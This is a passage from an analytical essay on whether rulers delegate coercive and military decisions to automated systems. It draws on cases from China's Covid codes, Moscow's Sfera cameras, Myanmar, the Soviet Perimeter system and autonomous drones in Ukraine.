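In October 2022, someone hung banners on Beijing's Sitong Bridge attacking the surveillance state and the "dictator". The next month, crowds in several cities protested against lockdowns, many of them holding up blank sheets of paper. This made the protest harder to suppress, because the sheets contained no forbidden words for a censor or a program to find. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that a system built to identify individuals worked poorly against so many people with the same complaint. The state put police on the streets and then gave way, announcing on 7 December the largest easing of controls since the pandemic began, while detaining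 or pressuring some protesters.

Anastasopoulos and Lian call this "threshold whiplash", a cycle in which a regime tightens its controls and then abruptly loosens them, and trace it to the calibration dilemma. The term fits these events only loosely, because Beijing stopped requiring the codes in most places rather than adjusting them to flag fewer people. Within a week, it also shut down the national app that recorded which cities people had visited.

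Automated controls therefore no longer determined who could move around, and no known system has replaced the codes with comparable power over the whole population. The use of technology to identify people did not shrink in the same way. According to Weber, China was still adopting new surveillance systems in 2025, but the power to confine people had mostly returned to officials.

This is the only one of the four countries where a government clearly took authority away from an automated system during unrest. The controls were straining the economy and local governments, officials had begun to describe the virus as milder, and the public was angry. These were probably the reasons, rather than fear of the system. People hated the rule itself, so they could still protest when the code worked exactly as intended, and neither better software nor more obedient police would have helped.

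### Moscow's metro and the Wagner mutiny

Sfera is a face-recognition system in the Moscow metro that alerts police when a wanted person passes a camera. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026), which compares six AI systems, describes it as a way to modernise fare payment that the state later turned against dissidents. That origin seems to fit Face Pay, a separate service that lets passengers pay with their faces, better than it fits Sfera. It is therefore uncertain whether protest had anything to do with Sfera's introduction, though the system has clearly been used against protesters.

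Sania and colleagues report that, as of 2022, police had detained 141 Moscow residents whom Sfera had identified, for taking part in protests. Many people who had joined earlier demonstrations said police arrested them ahead of major holidays, before any protest had taken place. A 2022 Russian law restricts the handling of biometric data but exempts the security agencies.

Sfera identifies people, but it also removes a decision. Officials choose whose face goes on the list and officers make the arrest, but nobody has to decide again that this person is worth stopping today, because every metro trip can set off an alert. An officer who might have let a harmless critic go home is less free to do so once the alert is on record. However, 141 is a small number in a city of about 13 million, and known activists on a list are the easiest kind of target for face recognition. Sfera would be much less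 useful against a crowd of first-time protesters.

Sfera was no use against the mutiny of June 2023. Yevgeny Prigozhin, who ran the Wagner mercenary group and had long been close to Vladimir Putin, turned his men against the defence ministry. They took over the army's southern headquarters in Rostov-on-Don and sent an armed column towards Moscow. Prigozhin was announcing his moves online, so the government did not need cameras to identify him. Putin's problem was that few units tried to stop the column. Wagner shot down several aircraft, but most of the troops along the route neither joined the mutiny nor fought it, which resembles the choice to stand aside in Paine's model. The march ended within about a day through a deal that Alexander Lukashenko, the ruler of Belarus, helped to broker.

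Putin's visible response was to arm people he trusted. Within days, Viktor Zolotov, the head of the National Guard and Putin's former bodyguard, said that the Guard would receive tanks and other heavy weapons, and a law that summer allowed this. Wagner handed over its own heavy weapons to the defence ministry, and Prigozhin died in a plane crash in August. Putin had eased one guardianship dilemma but accepted another, because a better-armed National Guard could one day threaten him too, even under a commander he knew well.

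A threat from elites gives a ruler the simplest motive for preferring machines to people, yet in the one clear case here, the 2023 mutiny in Russia, Putin responded by giving more weapons to loyal men. However, no machine available at the time could have defended Moscow alone, and the drones Russia was using in Ukraine needed human crews. Putin may also have increased electronic surveillance of his officers after the mutiny, which would probably have stayed secret. His public response shows which of his existing forces he trusted, but not what he would have done if he had had reliable robot guards.

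### Myanmar's cameras and its missing soldiers

The elected government of Aung San Suu Kyi bought the cameras that Myanmar's junta later used against the opposition. The capital, Naypyidaw, installed more than 300 cameras from the Chinese company Huawei that could recognise faces and number plates and alert the police to wanted people. They went into service in December 2020, before the army seized power on 1 February 2021, so their purchase was not a response to the junta's insecurity.

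The junta then extended camera surveillance to more cities, which is better evidence of what it wanted. The cameras could help find an activist whose face was already on file. Soldiers and police still had to search homes, hold the streets and break up the demonstrations, where they used live ammunition.

The cameras helped even less once the opposition took up arms. Much of the fighting was in the countryside and border regions, where there were few cameras and the army often did not control the roads. The army relied on ground troops, artillery and air strikes. An air force lets a ruler use much violence with few people, but aircraft cannot hold a town. The army lost large areas after a rebel offensive in October 2023.

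In February 2024, Myanmar's junta began to enforce conscription for young men and women. Its automated checks of travellers' identity details against government databases then helped officials catch people avoiding the draft as well as political opponents. Many of the conscripts did not want to serve, which gives commanders a stronger reason to want machines for security work than they had in 2021.

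## Weapons built under foreign threat

Myanmar's generals needed men to fight their own population, but a ruler at war with another state may want autonomous weapons even if all his soldiers are loyal. Enemy missiles can arrive within minutes, which leaves little time to decide how to respond. At the front, jamming can cut the radio link between a drone and its pilot. A drone that needs its pilot until the last second will then probably miss, while one that can finish the attack by itself may still hit.

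Mistakes at the front are also less dangerous to the ruler, because a faulty robot there may kill some of his soldiers, while one guarding the palace may kill him. False alarms are less of a problem too, because enemies are much more common at the front than dissidents are in a city. If half the vehicles on a stretch of front belong to the enemy, a system that is 99% accurate is right in 99 of every 100 alerts. If smoke and camouflage cut its accuracy to 90%, nine in ten alerts would still be right.

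Distrust of soldiers should matter less in such a war, since McMahon and Slantchev's model implies that a visible outside threat makes an army more loyal. Foreign threat should therefore increase delegation to AI mostly in weapons whose failure the ruler could survive. Nuclear missiles are based far from the capital, but they don't meet this condition because a single mistaken launch could provoke retaliation that destroys the regime.

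### Retaliation after the leaders are dead

Soviet leaders faced this problem in the 1970s and 1980s, when they feared an American first strike. In *Interviews and Discussions with Cold-War Era Planners and Analysts*, Vitalii Kataev, who worked on defence for the Communist Party's Central Committee, said that his department treated the early 1980s as a pre-war period and kept someone on duty every night. He thought that America's Pershing II missiles in Europe could only be meant for the leadership in Moscow, because they could not reach most Soviet missiles.

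In the same collection, Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces, explains how little time the leaders would have had. Satellites would detect a launch about 30 minutes before impact, but commanders would wait for radar confirmation, which would come about 14 minutes before impact. The order to retaliate took 13 seconds to reach the launch sites, so a leader could think for ten minutes and still have almost four left, provided he was alive and able to decide. Leonid Brezhnev might not have been able to. Burr and Savranskaya (2009), in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, retell a general's memory of a 1972 exercise in which Brezhnev trembled when asked to push a button. He did very little after a stroke in 1976.

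Soviet engineers designed a system called Perimeter, also known as the Dead Hand, to retaliate even if the leaders were dead. It used sensors and simple rules rather than AI, but it raised the same question about how much a machine should decide. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, made it public. Blair, an American nuclear specialist, had interviewed Russians who designed and operated it. It worked in four steps:

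1. In a crisis, the general staff sends a message that switches the system on. The message contains part of the codes that otherwise stop lower ranks from launching missiles without authority.
2. Sensors look for nuclear explosions and for a break in communications with the general staff.
3. If they detect both, a radio station sends a launch order to special rockets as far as 600 miles away.
4. These rockets fly over the Soviet missile fields for about half an hour, transmitting signals that fire the nuclear missiles without any action by local crews.

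On 13 November 1984, the Soviets tested Perimeter with real missiles. A radio station near Moscow launched a rocket that relayed the launch order to a missile in Kazakhstan, and the missile flew to a test area in Kamchatka. Perimeter went on combat duty in 1985, according to an essay by the journalist David Hoffman in West Hawaii Today (2012).

### Whether an officer had to approve the launch

People who knew the Perimeter system disagree about whether a person had to approve the launch order. Viktor Surikov, a missile engineer, gave his account in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, a study for the Pentagon (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull 1995). Valery Yarynich, a colonel who worked on Perimeter, gave his to an American journalist (Thompson 2009).

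| Witness | Account of the fully automatic version |
|---|---|
| Surikov, who designed its trigger | The chief of the general staff rejected it, and nobody built it |
| Andrian Danilevich, a senior general | The Soviets studied it, found it too dangerous and unreliable, and stopped |
| Yarynich | The high command rejected several such designs; in Perimeter, officers in a bunker can launch |
| Korobushin | It existed in 1992, switched off except in a crisis, and nobody needed to push a button |

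Surikov's account is hard to reconcile with Korobushin's. Surikov said that his institute's director and the party secretary responsible for military industry both approved the automatic trigger, but that Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev then rejected it on Korobushin's advice. Korobushin later said that the system was in place. One of them may have misremembered or misled the interviewer. They may also have meant different things by "automatic", since Perimeter would launch missiles without action by the missiles' own crews even if officers in a bunker had first approved the order.

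The version with officers in the chain seems more likely. Surikov had reason to boast about his invention but said that it came to nothing, and Danilevich and Yarynich also described the high command as unwilling. However, Burr and Savranskaya report that several interviewees, not just Korobushin, said the Soviets had deployed the automatic trigger. The interviewers wrote up the talks with Surikov and Korobushin from notes, years after the events. The Independent reported that when Blair's article appeared, other specialists thought its claims unlikely but possible.

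Even if officers had to approve the launch, they might have approved it automatically. Yarynich stressed that they "can" launch, not that they must. Thompson replies that they would be soldiers trained to follow checklists, sitting underground with strong evidence that the enemy had just destroyed their country. Blair describes the crew's job as carrying out "certain mechanical procedures", which leaves them even less to decide.

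### What the Soviet leadership gave up

In the likelier account, the Soviet leadership let machines detect the attack, pass on the codes and fire the missiles, but left people to switch the system on and order the launch. The people in the bunker would have been a handful of duty officers, so the leadership delegated its gravest decision to subordinates, to be made only if the leaders were dead or cut off.

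A leader lost little by delegating this decision, because he could not make it once he was dead. While he was alive, the danger was an accidental launch, and he reduced it by keeping the system off in normal times. This safeguard was weakest in a crisis, when the system would be on and sensors and communications might be under strain. But Perimeter could also make a crisis safer. A leader who knows that retaliation is certain can wait to see whether a warning is false, instead of firing at once for fear of losing the chance. Perimeter could have this effect even if it was kept secret, but a secret system could not deter the Americans, as Yarynich complained to Hoffman.

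The United States faced the same threat and delegated to people. Blair writes that American commanders had authority to order nuclear retaliation if they lost contact with the national leadership and saw signs of nuclear explosions. A democracy therefore trusted its generals with this decision, while a party-based autocracy built a largely automatic system for it. This fits a party that worried about officers with too much power, but geography could also explain it. The Soviet Union found it harder to deploy submarines, which can survive a first strike, and relied more on missiles in fixed silos.

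If Surikov is right, engineers and the party official who oversaw their industry pushed to delegate, and soldiers resisted. This fits what Burr and Savranskaya report from other former officials, who complained that the defence industry built weapons the armed forces did not want. Akhromeyev could overrule a party secretary on a technical matter and keep his job. An officer under a personalist ruler might find it harder to reject a machine that the ruler liked.

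### What drones in Ukraine decide alone

Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, both armies have used drones in enormous numbers, but how much the operators delegate to software varies widely. A pilot who watches the drone's video and steers it into the target delegates almost nothing. In some models, the pilot picks the target and software steers the last stretch, where jamming is often worst. A few drones can search an area and choose a target on their own. People choose the area and launch the drone, but nobody approves the particular attack.

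According to Severini's essay on robotic warfare, *War by Other Means* (2026), both sides have fielded fully autonomous drones, and these have killed people. Activists cited in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) say that drones able to strike independently have appeared in a few conflicts but are not widely used. Ukraine's military intelligence agency said in 2025 that one Russian model, the V2U, could find and select targets with AI. This is an enemy's description of what the drone can do, and it does not show how often Russian crews let it choose targets.

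Jamming has not always led to more autonomy. Russia and Ukraine also fly drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable, which carries the pilot's commands where radio would fail. The cable limits how far and how freely the drone can move. Both armies may accept these limits because they want to keep a pilot in control, or because autonomous software still misses too often. An army under heavy jamming can therefore keep people in charge if it accepts these limits.

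An army can use robots while delegating very little to AI. In December 2024, a Ukrainian brigade attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with armed ground robots and drones, without sending any soldiers onto the battlefield. The robots cleared mines and took ground, but soldiers piloted them from elsewhere. This put fewer Ukrainians in danger, and people still decided whom to shoot.

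### Ukraine as a comparison

Russia and Ukraine have both fielded autonomous weapons. Because Ukraine is a democracy, the comparison helps to separate the effects of war from those of autocracy. If fear of disloyal soldiers were the main reason for autonomous weapons, Ukraine should have little interest in them. War alone seems to be enough to make a government let some weapons select their targets.

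Severini's explanation is a difference in labour supply. Russia has more than three times Ukraine's population and has been willing to mobilise large numbers of men, but it has trouble getting advanced electronics. Ukraine is so short of soldiers that even an inferior robot may be worth buying if it saves a soldier. On this account, Ukraine, the democracy, has the stronger reason to automate. Vladimir Putin had good reason to worry about his troops' loyalty after the Wagner mutiny of 2023, but Russia has kept relying on large numbers of men at the front.

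The comparison does not rule out an effect of autocracy. Ukraine's shortage of soldiers could push it towards autonomous weapons while Putin's distrust of his officers pushes Russia the same way, so the two armies could end up with similar drones for different reasons. Counting how often each side's drones attack without human approval would help, but the counts would need to be adjusted for jamming, manpower and access to computer chips, which is hard to do with only two countries.

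### What China and Russia have accepted

In November 2024, Xi Jinping and President Joe Biden agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia was not a party to the agreement. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired American general, writes that the agreement is not binding. Shanahan saw no evidence at that time that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its formal decisions about nuclear weapons.

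Xi gave up little by making the promise, since PLA doctrine already reserves supreme command for humans. The promise also leaves a lot of room for machines, since an arrangement like Perimeter, in which officers in a bunker act on sensor readings, could satisfy it. Shanahan worries more about AI in the intelligence and surveillance systems that shape what leaders believe, because people under pressure tend to trust machines too much and may not know that AI produced some of the information they rely on.

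China could also face the kind of pressure that led to Perimeter. Yuan (2026), in *China and AI-Military Integration*, describes Chinese analysts who fear that American AI could find China's nuclear launchers on land and at sea, allowing the United States to destroy them before they fired. That fear gives a government a reason to make retaliation faster and more automatic. The same analysts also warn that AI would shorten the time for decisions, make errors when data are poor and be open to hacking. Yuan writes that nuclear states are already bringing AI into command and communications, a stronger claim than Shanahan made a year earlier. But a system that analyses warnings has much less authority than one that launches missiles.

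Governments have promised less about conventional weapons. On 21 November 2026, a United Nations conference in Geneva agreed to work out possible rules for autonomous weapons by 2028, but left open whether they would be binding. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but Russia, the United States and Israel opposed them, according to Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026). Russia's objections to the rules of procedure forced the cancellation of some formal meetings. The conference decides by consensus among 128 countries, so China and Russia both accepted the outcome, but it was only an agreement to work on a text for two more years.

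A Russian diplomat told a UN debate in 2023 that many delegations gave priority to human control, but "for the Russian Federation, the priorities are somewhat different". Hiebert quotes this remark in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* and calls China's position strategically ambiguous. China endorsed a declaration on responsible military AI in 2023, abstained from the next one and refused to sign the third, as did Russia, Israel and the United States. Since two of these four countries are democracies, opposition to limits on military AI seems to depend more on whether a country builds advanced weapons than on whether it is an autocracy.

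### From the front to the capital

Foreign threat has clearly increased delegation at the front, where some drones now choose their own targets. There is much less evidence of this at higher levels of command. Soviet commanders apparently refused to let a machine start a nuclear war even when they expected an American attack, and China has agreed to leave that decision to people.

Severini expects the effects to reach domestic politics eventually, because a state with robot soldiers would depend less on its citizens and more on the companies that make the robots. The essay's example of such a company's power is Elon Musk's refusal to let Ukraine use the Starlink satellite network in waters near Crimea.

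A government could quickly move drones from the front to the capital, and war leaves it with factories, stocks of cheap drones and thousands of trained pilots. But the reasons for making drones autonomous are weaker when the targets are protesters. Protesters seldom have military jammers, so a pilot can keep control of a drone over a city square. Software that recognises tanks would do little to help identify organisers in a crowd, and drones designed to explode on their targets cannot be used to make arrests. A ruler who trusts a few hundred pilots could therefore use these weapons against his own people without delegating any more decisions to software.

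A ruler who did not trust his drone pilots would have a reason to let the drones choose targets at home. But he would still need people to maintain and program the drones, and after a war most of those people would be soldiers or engineers who had worked with the army.
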